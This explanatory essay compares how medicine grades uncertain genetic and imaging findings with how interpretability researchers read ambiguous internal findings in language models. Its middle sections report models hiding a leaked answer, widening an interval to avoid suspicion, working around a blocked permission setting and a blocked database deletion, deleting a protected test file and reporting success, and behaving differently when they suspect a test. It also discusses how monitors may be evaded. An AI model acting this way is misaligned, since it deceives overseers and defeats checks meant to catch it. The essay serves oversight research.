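# Findings of uncertain significance: what genetics and medical imaging offer for ambiguous findings inside AI models

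## Basic terms from diagnosis and from interpretability

A finding of uncertain significance is a test result that appears to be real but nobody can yet call harmless or harmful. Doctors regularly see such findings in genetics and medical imaging, and have worked out rules for grading them, following them up and telling patients about them. Similar findings now turn up in interpretability, the study of what happens inside large language models (the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants).

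The younger sister of the tennis player Chris Evert had ovarian cancer and took a genetic test. According to the patient organisation FORCE (2022), the test showed a change in BRCA1, a gene in which some changes raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Nobody knew whether this one did. Geneticists call such a result a variant of uncertain significance, or VUS.

The other case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the company gave to a small group of partners. During training, the model had to make a code change that involved deleting files. Because of a bug, it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. As it considered this route, a pattern of internal activity that researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" appeared.

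People can err by overreacting to a real signal of unknown meaning or by ignoring it. A variant of uncertain significance (VUS) should not change a patient's treatment, yet *Communication about genetic testing with breast and ovarian cancer patients*, a review of earlier research, describes a study of only 17 patients with a VUS in which 77 per cent took the result to mean that their variant caused disease. Half of those patients had risk-reducing surgery, which is irreversible, within a year. But ignoring a variant that does cause cancer can be fatal. Similarly, developers who treat every active "guilt" feature as misconduct will throw away good solutions, and those who ignore all of them may train a bad habit into a model.

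### What a positive result is worth

Doctors judge a test by comparing it with a reference test, the "gold standard", whose answer they accept as the truth. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. The biopsy was the reference, and the test being judged was PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the prostate.

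Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. At a cut-off of 0.08, PSA density flagged 489 of the 499 men with significant cancer, or 98 per cent. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, and here it was only 263 of 1,663, or 16 per cent. Raising the cut-off to 0.15 increased specificity to 57 per cent but reduced sensitivity to 72 per cent, so setting a cut-off means choosing between more missed cases and more false alarms.

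The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and so the probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease. For PSA density it was 489 of 1,889, or 26 per cent. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends heavily on the prior probability, meaning how likely the condition was before anyone saw the result. If nothing else is known about a person, the prior probability is the prevalence of the condition in the group.

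*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) gives an example from Germany's public health institute, in which a rapid coronavirus test has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. The table applies the test to two groups of 10,000 people, with counts rounded to whole numbers.

| | 5 people infected | 1,000 people infected |
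|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive test | 4 | 800 |
| Infected, negative test | 1 | 200 |
| Not infected, positive test | 200 | 180 |
| Not infected, negative test | 9,795 | 8,820 |
| Positive predictive value | 2.0% (4 of 204) | 81.6% (800 of 980) |

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prior) / (sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior))

The same calculation is easier in odds. A positive result from this test multiplies the odds of infection by 40, which is 0.80 divided by 0.02. Odds of 1 to 9 become 40 to 9, a probability of 81.6 per cent, while odds of 1 to 1,999 become 40 to 1,999, a probability of only 2 per cent.

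Most people, including doctors, get this wrong, usually by mistaking the sensitivity for the predictive value. Hefter and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 79 per cent of 160 gynaecologists failed a breast cancer problem of this type. In their own survey of 86 physicians and students, the physicians did not score significantly better than the students.

### Tools for looking inside a language model

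A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the text it processes. Activations carry a great deal of information about the model's computations, but a person cannot read them directly. An internal finding is a result about what a model represents or computes that researchers obtain by examining its activations, not only its outputs.

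A feature is a direction in the space of activations, and it is active when the activations point partly along it. Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, writes the approximation of an activation *h* as *b* + *Dz*. The columns of *D* are the features, *b* is a constant, and *z* lists how strongly each feature is active, with most entries at zero. Training rewards close reconstruction and few active features, but it doesn't reward features for matching human concepts.

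A probe is a detector for a concept that researchers choose in advance. Anthropic built one to look for signs that Mythos Preview took a situation to be a test. It averaged the model's activations on prompts that announced a test and on matched prompts that didn't, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that researchers can compare new activations against.

An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activation and describes it in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train it alongside a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. This training does not directly reward true statements, and the verbalizer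 does invent details.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered a model that was about to use "rabbit" as the last word of a rhyme. They edited the verbalizer's description to mention a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

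A successful intervention shows only what the added vector can do, and the unaltered model may have produced its behaviour by another route. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a pathway that had been dormant until the researchers intervened. Removing a feature can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that uses the feature may still behave normally without it if a second pathway has the same effect.

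### Why a feature's label is an inference

The dictionary entry for the "guilt" feature is a list of numbers. Researchers add the name "guilt" after looking at the texts on which the feature is most active. According to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), current dictionaries hold between a hundred thousand and ten million features per model, too many for people to inspect, so a language model usually writes the labels. Researchers then check whether a label predicts when the feature will be active on new text.

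Lamsiyah and colleagues write that "a feature description is a hypothesis about its behavior." They rank how well such a hypothesis can be supported. A label that rests on selected examples has weak support. It has more if it predicts activity on unseen texts, both those that should activate the feature and those that should not. Strong support requires testing the label on hard cases, such as texts about embarrassment or apology for a feature labelled "guilt", and checking that it separates the feature from its neighbours. The last check matters because one accurate description can fit many features.

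A feature's label can also describe a wider range of texts than the feature responds to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) applied the diagnostic term "sensitivity" to features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They showed a language model texts that activated a feature, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new ones activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with clear, well-scored labels, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters found 79 per cent of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of the new texts that did activate the feature, so bad test texts do not explain the misses. The study left out rare features and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples, so it covers only about a fifth of the features sampled.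 Even so, an inactive "deception" feature is poor evidence that a model is being honest, because the feature may miss some deceptive text.

### Misalignment, and the lack of a biopsy

The condition researchers worry about is misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. Anthropic tracks misaligned actions including cheating on tasks, exceeding what the user authorised, concealment and destruction of data. A single such action is evidence of the tendency, as a symptom is evidence of a disease. An internal finding is usually less direct evidence. In the file-emptying case, it is doubtful whether even the action was misaligned, because the tool was missing by accident and nobody had meant to forbid deletion.

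A urologist can settle a doubtful result with a biopsy, but interpretability researchers mostly have no equivalent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used a verbalizer to look for a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested, acknowledge that a model's underlying beliefs cannot be observed. They checked whether the readings moved in the expected direction, such as being higher in tests than in ordinary use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. If none of the 50 contained real suspicion, the specificity is 96 per cent, though the sample is very small. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because nobody can collect transcripts that certainly contain suspicion. Researchers can partly work around this by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether an investigator finds the fault, but a planted fault may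 be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

Prior probability matters as much in interpretability as in a clinic. When Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview during training, it flagged any transcript in which a chosen feature peaked at or above the 99th percentile of a calibration set. On similar material, this threshold flags about one transcript in a hundred, however common or rare misconduct is. If one transcript in 10,000 contained real deception and the feature never missed it, the threshold would flag about a hundred of those 10,000 transcripts, and only one of them would contain deception. Anthropic then set aside flagged transcripts in which the model was merely reading or writing fiction about the concept, and staff reviewed the most worrying of the rest by hand.

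### Three sources of ambiguity

A finding can be ambiguous because the measurement may be wrong. The 200 healthy people with positive tests in the table are one example, and invented details from a verbalizer are another. For a text about Korean historical records, the output of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizer included the false claim that the text referred to a particular chronicle. The remedy is to repeat the measurement or use a second method. The verbalizer's claims were right more often about general themes than about specifics, and they were more likely to be true when they recurred across neighbouring tokens.

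Repeating a measurement does not help when the measurement is correct but its meaning is unknown. A laboratory that sequences a VUS a second time will find the same variant. The NHS Genomics Education Programme's *Variant of uncertain significance (VUS)* explains that there is not enough data to call the variant harmless or disease-causing. Classifying it takes another kind of evidence, such as whether relatives who carry it are ill. Similarly, researchers may agree that a "guilt" feature is active but disagree about whether it reflects a judgement on the model's own action or only the subject matter of the task.

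Even when the meaning of a finding is clear, the outcome can be unpredictable. *Written communication of whole genome sequencing results*, an evaluation of letters to patients in the NHS, found this uncertainty in 12 of 13 letters that gave a firm diagnosis. One letter explained that nobody could predict how severely the condition would affect children. Anthropic had a similar problem with a feature for unsafe and risky code. When an early version of Mythos Preview was hunting for login credentials in one session, strong steering towards the feature made the model refuse to continue. In some other settings, moderate steering towards features of this type made misconduct more frequent, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Knowing what such a feature stands for was not enough to predict what the model would do. Watching behaviour over time might help with that prediction, but more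 study of the label would not.

One finding can be uncertain in all of these ways. In the file-emptying episode, the label "guilt and shame" may be too loose. Even if the label is accurate, it may not show that the model represented its own action as wrong, which is how Anthropic's researchers interpreted it. They were also concerned that training on the episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions elsewhere, but they described this effect only as possible in principle.

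## Internal findings in language models that can be read more than one way

The file-emptying episode is one of about a dozen in the section of Anthropic's Mythos Preview report on the model's internals. Most of these analyses used earlier versions of the model, so the behaviour may not be typical of the version partners received. Anthropic believes reckless actions are much rarer and milder in the final version. The report presents the model's actions, its written reasoning and the readings from its activations side by side, so outsiders can check how well the evidence supports each conclusion.

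### How the monitoring pipeline works

The file-emptying episode came to light during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic monitored this stage with features from a sparse autoencoder, which it had trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The procedure ran as follows:

1. Researchers listed concepts to look for in advance. They included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended.
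2. An automated system built contrastive pairs, meaning matched texts that differ in whether the concept is present. The researchers used these to find the features that correspond to each concept, and added some features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.
3. At intervals during training, they sampled transcripts and recorded how strongly each feature was active at its peak.
4. They flagged a transcript if the peak reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
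5. Claude, Anthropic's own model, sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the researchers removed those with a dull explanation, such as fiction.
6. They filtered the remaining clusters for notable or worrying behaviour and read the most worrying ones themselves.

The pipeline resembles a medical screening programme, so it would help to know how many of its alarms were false. Anthropic presents a few examples "out of many more" and does not count the flagged transcripts that turned out to be harmless. The examples show that feature activity can lead researchers to odd behaviour, but not what share of flags deserves attention. They are also the most striking cases, because the last two steps select for them.

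Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline had exposed, but it never rewarded or penalised the model for the feature activity. Training against that activity could make later monitoring less reliable, because a model might learn to misbehave without activating the feature.

In some flagged transcripts, the model's actions are enough to explain the label. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and the model found the grading criteria. In another transcript, features for snooping and for bypassing security were active as the model got around the limits of its tools. A reader who saw only the actions would probably have had some concern about both. Emptying the files is harder to judge because it looks like a sensible response to a missing tool.

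### The emptied files

If Anthropic's interpretation of the "guilt" feature is right, the model believed it was breaking an implied restriction and went ahead anyway, and training then rewarded it for doing so. If this behaviour spread to other tasks, as feared, it would be a form of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated settings.

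But the feature may have been responding to something less serious. The model was about to overwrite files, which is usually destructive, because the normal method had failed. Texts about failure, damage and workarounds may activate a "guilt" feature even when nobody in them has done wrong. On this reading, the model did not represent whether it was allowed to empty the files, and rewarding a valid solution did not teach it anything bad.

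Researchers could help decide between these readings by giving the model the same task with explicit permission to empty the files, then checking whether the feature is still active. If it is, it probably isn't tracking a broken rule. Anthropic describes no such comparison for this episode. The obvious fix is to supply the missing deletion tool. This is easy and makes sense under either reading, so the ambiguity need not delay it.

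### The blocked permissions setting

In a coding session, the model tried to write a script containing a setting that switches off permission checks. A safety classifier, a separate program that screens the model's actions, blocked it. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then immediately planned to leave the setting out of the script and have the user add it later. A "policy violation" feature was active both when the model first tried to include the setting and when it accepted the block.

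As the model wrote this plan, several features related to secrecy, evasion and policy violation were active, but the plan mentioned none of these. This looks like a model hiding its intentions. However, the activation verbalizer's output described the task as legitimately needing the setting and called leaving the choice to the user "the right call".

Anthropic reconciles the two by arguing that the features track the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong. A locksmith who opens a door for its owner also thinks about how to defeat a lock. The plan also included a comment telling the user to add the setting, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to include.

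The less charitable reading is that the model recognised a violation and rationalised it. The verbalizer's output cannot rule this out, because a description of a justification looks much the same whether the justification is sincere or convenient. The verbalizer's account of a legitimate task comes from the initial block, whereas the secrecy features were active later, as the model wrote the workaround, so the two findings may describe different stages of one process. The classifier then blocked the workaround too, and the model stopped and wrote a clean script, which is mildly reassuring.

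Anthropic's tools also disagreed about a case in which the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. On roughly a tenth of the tokens, the verbalizer described the model as thinking about how a grader would judge its work. The researchers found no autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader, though one for self-aware rule-breaking was active. They were inclined to trust the verbalizer because the theme recurred so often, and suspected that their autoencoder was too small to have learned the missing feature.

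That is a reasonable judgement, since a verbalizer's claims are more reliable when they recur. But the presence of a concept does not show how the model is using it. The instructions in this session said that most of the reward would come from making failing tests pass, so some representation of grading is unsurprising. Anthropic did not test whether that representation influenced the deletion. The researchers decided case by case how to weigh evidence that pointed in different directions, while genetics has explicit rules for doing so, which the next section describes.

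### The leaked answer

Sometimes the internal and visible evidence agree. In one session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing its source. It also deliberately widened the confidence interval, the range of values around its estimate, so that the precision would not arouse suspicion, and wrote that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

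Anthropic's readings of the model's internals help show when the misconduct began. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it saw the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active. Features related to avoiding suspicion and to strategic manipulation were active as the model chose the interval. The verbalizer's descriptions closely matched this sequence, including one about cheating "while maintaining plausible deniability".

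There is little room for an innocent interpretation here, mainly because of what the model wrote and did. A reader without access to the activations could reach the same conclusion from the model's stated reason for widening the interval. The internal measurements add detail and support the claim that the search itself was accidental, but for the reasons given earlier, the absence of an active feature is weak evidence.

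In another session, the model found a way to make a change with privileges it was not supposed to have, and it designed the change to disable itself afterwards. The model wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic accepts is technically plausible. But during the clean-up, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active and the verbalizer described the aim as avoiding detection. The model had also called its own approach "sneaky". Anthropic classes both sessions as cover-ups and has not seen this behaviour in the final version. The classification is less secure for this session, because the model gave an innocent written reason for the self-disabling change and the evidence against that reason comes largely from internal readings.

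### Whether the model believes it is being tested

Developers test models by placing them in invented situations and watching what they do. If a model recognises the test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Anthropic calls this recognition verbalized when the model mentions it in its reasoning or reply, and unverbalized when only internal evidence suggests it.

To measure test awareness, the researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies, where the model often stores information about what it will write next, and graded the descriptions it produced. They found no sign of test awareness in 83.0 per cent of the model's turns. Awareness appeared in 7.6 per cent, though in most of these the model did not mention it, and 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. Even if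 every other turn was graded correctly, the true share of turns with test awareness could be anywhere from 7.6 to 17.0 per cent, depending on how the ambiguous turns should be classified.

The figure also depends on whether conversations or whole audits are counted. An audit can contain several conversations, and 71.3 per cent of these showed no unverbalized awareness. Most whole audits contained at least some, though this may partly be because certain audits end with a conversation that discusses evaluation openly.

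For comparison, the researchers examined 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company. Only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 per cent, showed signs of test awareness. This suggests that the verbalizer does not indicate test awareness indiscriminately. But many of the audits involve high stakes, unlike routine coding, and Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in real high-stakes situations. Conversations from such situations would be a better control, but they are harder to collect.

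A second method, a probe for test awareness, gave limited support because it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Anthropic therefore put more trust in transcripts that both methods flagged, and drew its published examples from them. In one, a simulated bank customer asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts and gave hints that led the model to suspect suicidal thoughts. The model gently offered crisis resources, and its written reasoning treated the customer as a real person in possible distress, but the verbalizer's output described the exchange as a safety test.

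The reading was correct, since the customer was simulated, but its importance is unclear. The model may have offered help because it believed someone was grading it. It may equally have noticed that the conversation resembled a test, but would have offered the same help to anyone. The reply is the same in both cases, but only the first would make the test misleading.

Anthropic tested this on an earlier version of the model by subtracting directions related to test awareness from its activations during audits, and comparing the results with those from subtracting unrelated directions. Suppressing awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest effect was on cooperation with human misuse. The effect on deception was small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two of its predecessors did without any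 intervention. Awareness of being tested therefore seems to improve behaviour somewhat on average, but the experiment can't show whether it affected the model's behaviour in the conversation with the bank customer.

### The dual role of features for bad conduct

An active feature is harder to interpret because it does not always push the model towards the behaviour in its label. Strong steering towards the "unsafe and risky code" feature, for example, made the model refuse to keep searching for credentials. Steering away from the feature in the same session also stopped the search, but in that case the model did the task by ordinary means and seemed not to consider searching at all.

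Anthropic's explanation is that such features encode both the content of a bad action and a negative attitude towards it. A moderate increase makes the action more prominent and can make it more likely, as happened in some other settings. A larger increase also strengthens the negative attitude, which causes a refusal. To support this, the researchers compared the feature with directions for different emotions and found that the ten most similar were all negative and agitated, including "disgusted" and "enraged". But the resemblance was weak. The highest similarity was 0.13, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

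The refusals appeared well before the model's output became incoherent, which suggests that strong steering had not simply damaged the model. A more serious limitation is that steering adds the same vector at every token, whereas a feature in an ordinary transcript rises and falls over the text. A high natural peak is therefore not equivalent to strong steering, and the experiment does not show the level at which an unaltered model would refuse.

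Anthropic tested how emotion directions affect destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. It cut off real coding transcripts just before the model took such an action and had the model continue each one many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, and steering towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer, apparently because negative states led the model to deliberate more before acting. Even without steering, positive emotion directions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought.

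A monitor that flagged "paranoia" and ignored "relaxed" would have got the risk backwards in these cases. An active "unsafe code" feature may mean that the model is about to do something risky or about to decline. Anthropic found that individual features' causal effects often changed during the later stages of training, so an interpretation that was right for one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

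### Whether "deception" corresponds to anything inside a model

Some interpretability researchers doubt that better features would resolve cases like these. Words such as "belief", "intention" and "deception" describe what an agent is trying to do, and a deception detector has to infer this from features and circuits, which describe how a network computes. These researchers point out that nobody has established how intentions relate to computations.

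The relationship between an internal representation and a behavior may sometimes be simple. Researchers have found a direction in some models that reliably triggers a refusal, so reading it is almost as good as knowing that the model will refuse. Deception could be much more complicated. To deceive strategically, a model must represent the world and itself, predict what people will believe, pursue a goal over time, and hide its reasoning from anyone monitoring it. Each of these abilities might have its own internal representation, with no single representation for deception. A model might also use several overlapping mechanisms, depending on how a question is phrased.

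A more troubling possibility is that deception has no separate parts to find. A chess program that searches through possible moves can be said to know that one move is better than another, but this knowledge lies in the whole search, and there may be no single quantity in the program that contains it. If deception is like this, looking for a deception feature is a mistake, because deception belongs to the model's computation as a whole and not to any one part of it.

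The reply is that this standard is too high. Refusal shows that at least some intentional states have usable representations. Evidence also suggests that models can assess whether a statement is true separately from deciding whether to lie about it. If so, researchers could catch some lies by checking whether what a model says conflicts with what it represents as true, without a general theory of how intentions arise from computations.

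The doubters accept that this may work in some cases but question how widely it applies. It is easier to find a model's representation of a fixed fact, such as which country Paris is in, than of a judgement, such as whether a safeguard is adequate. The method would also miss a model that tells people what they want to hear without tracking whether what it says is true. They concede that a probe for one bad behaviour might be useful even if the general problem remains unsolved. Someone would still have to decide which examples count as that behaviour, which usually means judging intentions.

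Both sides accept that simple correspondences exist for some states, but they differ over how much to rely on finding one for deception. The doubters' point is strong for the blocked permissions setting. The secrecy features are good evidence that the model's computation involved secrecy in some way, but whether the model meant to deceive depends on what it would have done in other circumstances, for example if it had expected the user to object. Researchers cannot tell this from a single set of activations, but they could rerun the session with such details changed, which is often easier than finding a mechanism.

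### Findings in later models

Anthropic's reports now regularly include internal findings of this type, although the wording varies. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 is "aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly or destructively for a user. The company was more cautious about Mythos Preview's credential search, where it found signs that the model knew its actions might be unsafe but no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. The word "aware" could refer to either kind of knowledge.

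For Claude Opus 5, in July, Anthropic reversed the order of the search. It began with transcripts that its behaviour monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. It then told a Claude-based investigator with access to a verbalizer to look for internal states that conflicted with the model's stated reasoning or went beyond it. Claude grouped the findings by theme, and people reviewed the result. Starting from suspicious behaviour raises the prior probability that a finding matters. But this approach would probably have missed the file-emptying episode, in which the behaviour looked harmless. An investigator told to find conflicts may also find too many.

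The most common themes included awareness that an action was destructive or out of scope, awareness of making up facts, and reasoning about a grader. In an expense audit, for example, the model noticed that two rules applied to one receipt and that adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and note the overlap, but its final answer gave the inflated total without the note. The instructions had not mentioned grading, yet the verbalizer's output included a thought that the grader might be lenient. The model may have knowingly left out the note, or it may have forgotten it and the verbalizer may have added a motive that played no part. Either way, the total is wrong and a user would want it corrected.

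The interpretation matters more in a case where the model tried to delete records from a live database and a policy blocked it. The model considered handing the task back to the user but used a workaround instead. Just before it did so, the verbalizer's output suggested that the model believed the user had already approved, although the transcript contains no approval. If the model really believed this, it made a factual mistake, and the remedy is to make it better at tracking permissions. If it invented the approval as an excuse, the problem is its motive, which better tracking wouldn't fix. The verbalizer may also have fabricated the approval, in which case the model never represented one.

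Anthropic gave an explicit verdict on only one of the examples it illustrated. When Opus 5 wrote notes for its own future sessions, the verbalizer often described them using the term "self-preservation". The descriptions were in the third person and did not express a wish to survive. Since the task allowed the model to leave notes, the term may mean little more than saving information. Anthropic did not regard this as concerning in itself but recommended continued monitoring. A doctor might say much the same about a small nodule on a scan, but would normally add when to look again and what change would be cause for alarm, which Anthropic did not do.

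The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Opus 5 before its release, found a similar ambiguity in the model's behaviour. When asked to tell real usage data from synthetic copies, the model was right 95 per cent of the time. In the institute's main test, it mentioned unprompted that it might be being tested in only 9.8 per cent of cases. The low figure could mean that it rarely suspected a test, or that it often did but did not say so. In a statement that Anthropic reproduces, the institute warns that good results may therefore not represent behaviour in real use.

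None of these findings appears to have driven Anthropic's overall judgement of risk. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its September report on Claude Mythos 5.1, but attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The estimate was still "low" when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

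Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

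In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) explains that Anthropic also used a graded scale for internal findings in these models. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that the state is absent, and scores of 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the state is unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or more mean that the readings link the state to a concrete choice. For test awareness, 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with the 7.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, because that measure counted single turns and did not require a link to a choice.

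The scale improves on a bare label because it separates a state that is merely present from one that seems to affect behaviour. However, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A high score is also still a judge's interpretation of the readings. To find out whether awareness altered the model's choices, researchers would have to suppress it and compare the results, as Anthropic did with the early version of Mythos Preview.

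## How genetics grades the evidence for a variant

Before 2015, American laboratories had categories for genetic variants but no detailed rules for choosing between them, and they reported many variants as the cause of a disease on too little evidence. The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) then agreed on a common method, published in *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015). UK laboratories adopted it a year later. The method covers Mendelian disorders, which a change in a single gene can cause.

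### The five categories

A laboratory places each variant in one of five categories: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. The category applies to a named disease and inheritance pattern, since some variants cause disease only in people who inherit two faulty copies of the gene. "Likely" means more than 90 per cent certainty, a figure that Richards and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. Cancer researchers had proposed 95 per cent, but the working group thought doctors and patients would tolerate slightly more error.

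The category describes the variant, not the patient. *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* (Laner, 2026) distinguishes classifying a variant, which means estimating how likely it is to cause a disease, from interpreting it, which means determining whether it explains a particular patient's illness. Someone can carry a pathogenic variant and be ill for another reason. A laboratory should therefore not call the same variant pathogenic in one patient and harmless in another.

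### Kinds and strengths of evidence

The guidelines contain 28 criteria. Each counts for or against pathogenicity and has a default strength, which a scientist can raise or lower if the data are unusually good or poor. The table lists the main criteria.

| Evidence | Towards pathogenic | Towards benign |
|---|---|---|
| Population frequency | Absent from large databases (moderate) | More common than the disease allows (strong); frequency above 5 per cent (sufficient alone) |
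| Computer prediction | Programs agree that the change is damaging (supporting) | Programs agree that it is harmless (supporting) |
| Laboratory function test | Established test shows damage (strong) | Established test shows no damage (strong) |
| Inheritance in families | Several ill relatives carry the variant (supporting, or higher with more data) | Ill relatives lack the variant (strong) |
| New variant in the patient | Neither parent has it (strong if tests confirm parentage, otherwise moderate) | |
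| Match with symptoms | Symptoms point to one genetic disease (supporting) | Another genetic cause explains the illness (supporting) |
| Type of change | Gene makes no working product, where such a loss causes the disease (very strong) | Silent change with no predicted effect (supporting) |

The strength given to each kind of evidence reflects how easily it can mislead. Absence from a database is only moderate evidence because many harmless variants are unique to one family. Prediction programs were 65 to 80 per cent accurate on known disease variants, and most labelled too many harmless variants as harmful. A variant that several ill relatives share may just be close to the true cause on the same chromosome, so that they inherit the two together.

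Function tests can count as strong evidence because they measure a variant's effect directly, but their quality varies. Measuring an enzyme in a patient's own tissue gives better evidence than measuring a protein produced outside the body, and testing everything the protein does gives better evidence than testing one step.

The guidelines then give rules for combining criteria. For example, two strong criteria make a variant pathogenic, and one strong criterion with one moderate criterion makes it likely pathogenic. A variant is uncertain if the evidence satisfies none of the rules, or if the evidence for and against pathogenicity is contradictory.

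### Why "uncertain" covers so much

This default labels as uncertain both a variant that nobody has studied and one that damages the protein in a laboratory test but also appears in healthy adults. The unstudied variant needs more data. For the other, somebody has to work out which evidence is misleading, and more data of the same kind may not help.

Lack of data is very common. ClinVar, a public database of classifications, has more than four million unique variants, and 78 per cent of them each have a classification from only one laboratory, according to *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, an ACMG statement (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026). Most of these variants have probably been found in only one person.

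The label also covers any probability from 10 to 90 per cent that a variant is pathogenic. A doctor who reads "uncertain" on a report can't tell whether the variant is probably harmless or nearly meets the standard for likely pathogenic.

The UK guidelines, *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024* (Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024), accept the label "uncertain significance" when the evidence conflicts and is equally strong on each side. But they say that a scientist should not keep a variant in this category just because it is rare when everything else suggests that it is benign. To make such judgements consistently, scientists need a way to weigh strong evidence against weak evidence.

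The 2015 working group considered a points system for this purpose, and most of the specialists it consulted preferred one. The group decided against it because exact points would suggest more precision than the science supported.

### From strengths to probabilities

Three years later, Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues (2018) put the guidelines in mathematical form in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*. They treated each criterion as a multiplier on the odds that a variant is pathogenic. Very strong evidence multiplies the odds by 350. The multiplier for each lower level is the square root of the one above, which gives 18.7 for strong, 4.33 for moderate and 2.08 for supporting evidence.

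Because each level is the square root of the next, the multipliers can be converted into simple points. Supporting evidence is worth 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8. Evidence that a variant is benign earns negative points. The scientist adds up the points and converts the total as follows:

odds multiplier = 350^(points/8)

probability = (multiplier × prior) / (multiplier × prior + 1 − prior)

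The prior probability is set at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. With no points, it stays there. Three points multiply the odds by 9, which makes them even, so the probability is 50 per cent. Five points give 81 per cent, and six give 90 per cent, the threshold for likely pathogenic. Ten points give 99.4 per cent, which is above the 99 per cent needed for pathogenic.

Although a committee wrote the 2015 rules without this arithmetic, only two of the 18 combinations were inconsistent with it. Two strong criteria make a variant pathogenic under the rules, but they total 8 points, or 97.5 per cent, which is only likely pathogenic. One very strong and one moderate criterion total 10 points, which is pathogenic, but the rules call the variant only likely pathogenic.

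Switching to points changes few classifications. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information*, a study of the guidelines that expert panels use, found that 299 of 6,606 variants, or 4.5 per cent, changed category. Some of these changes would matter to patients, such as the 43 of 1,773 variants classified as pathogenic that became uncertain.

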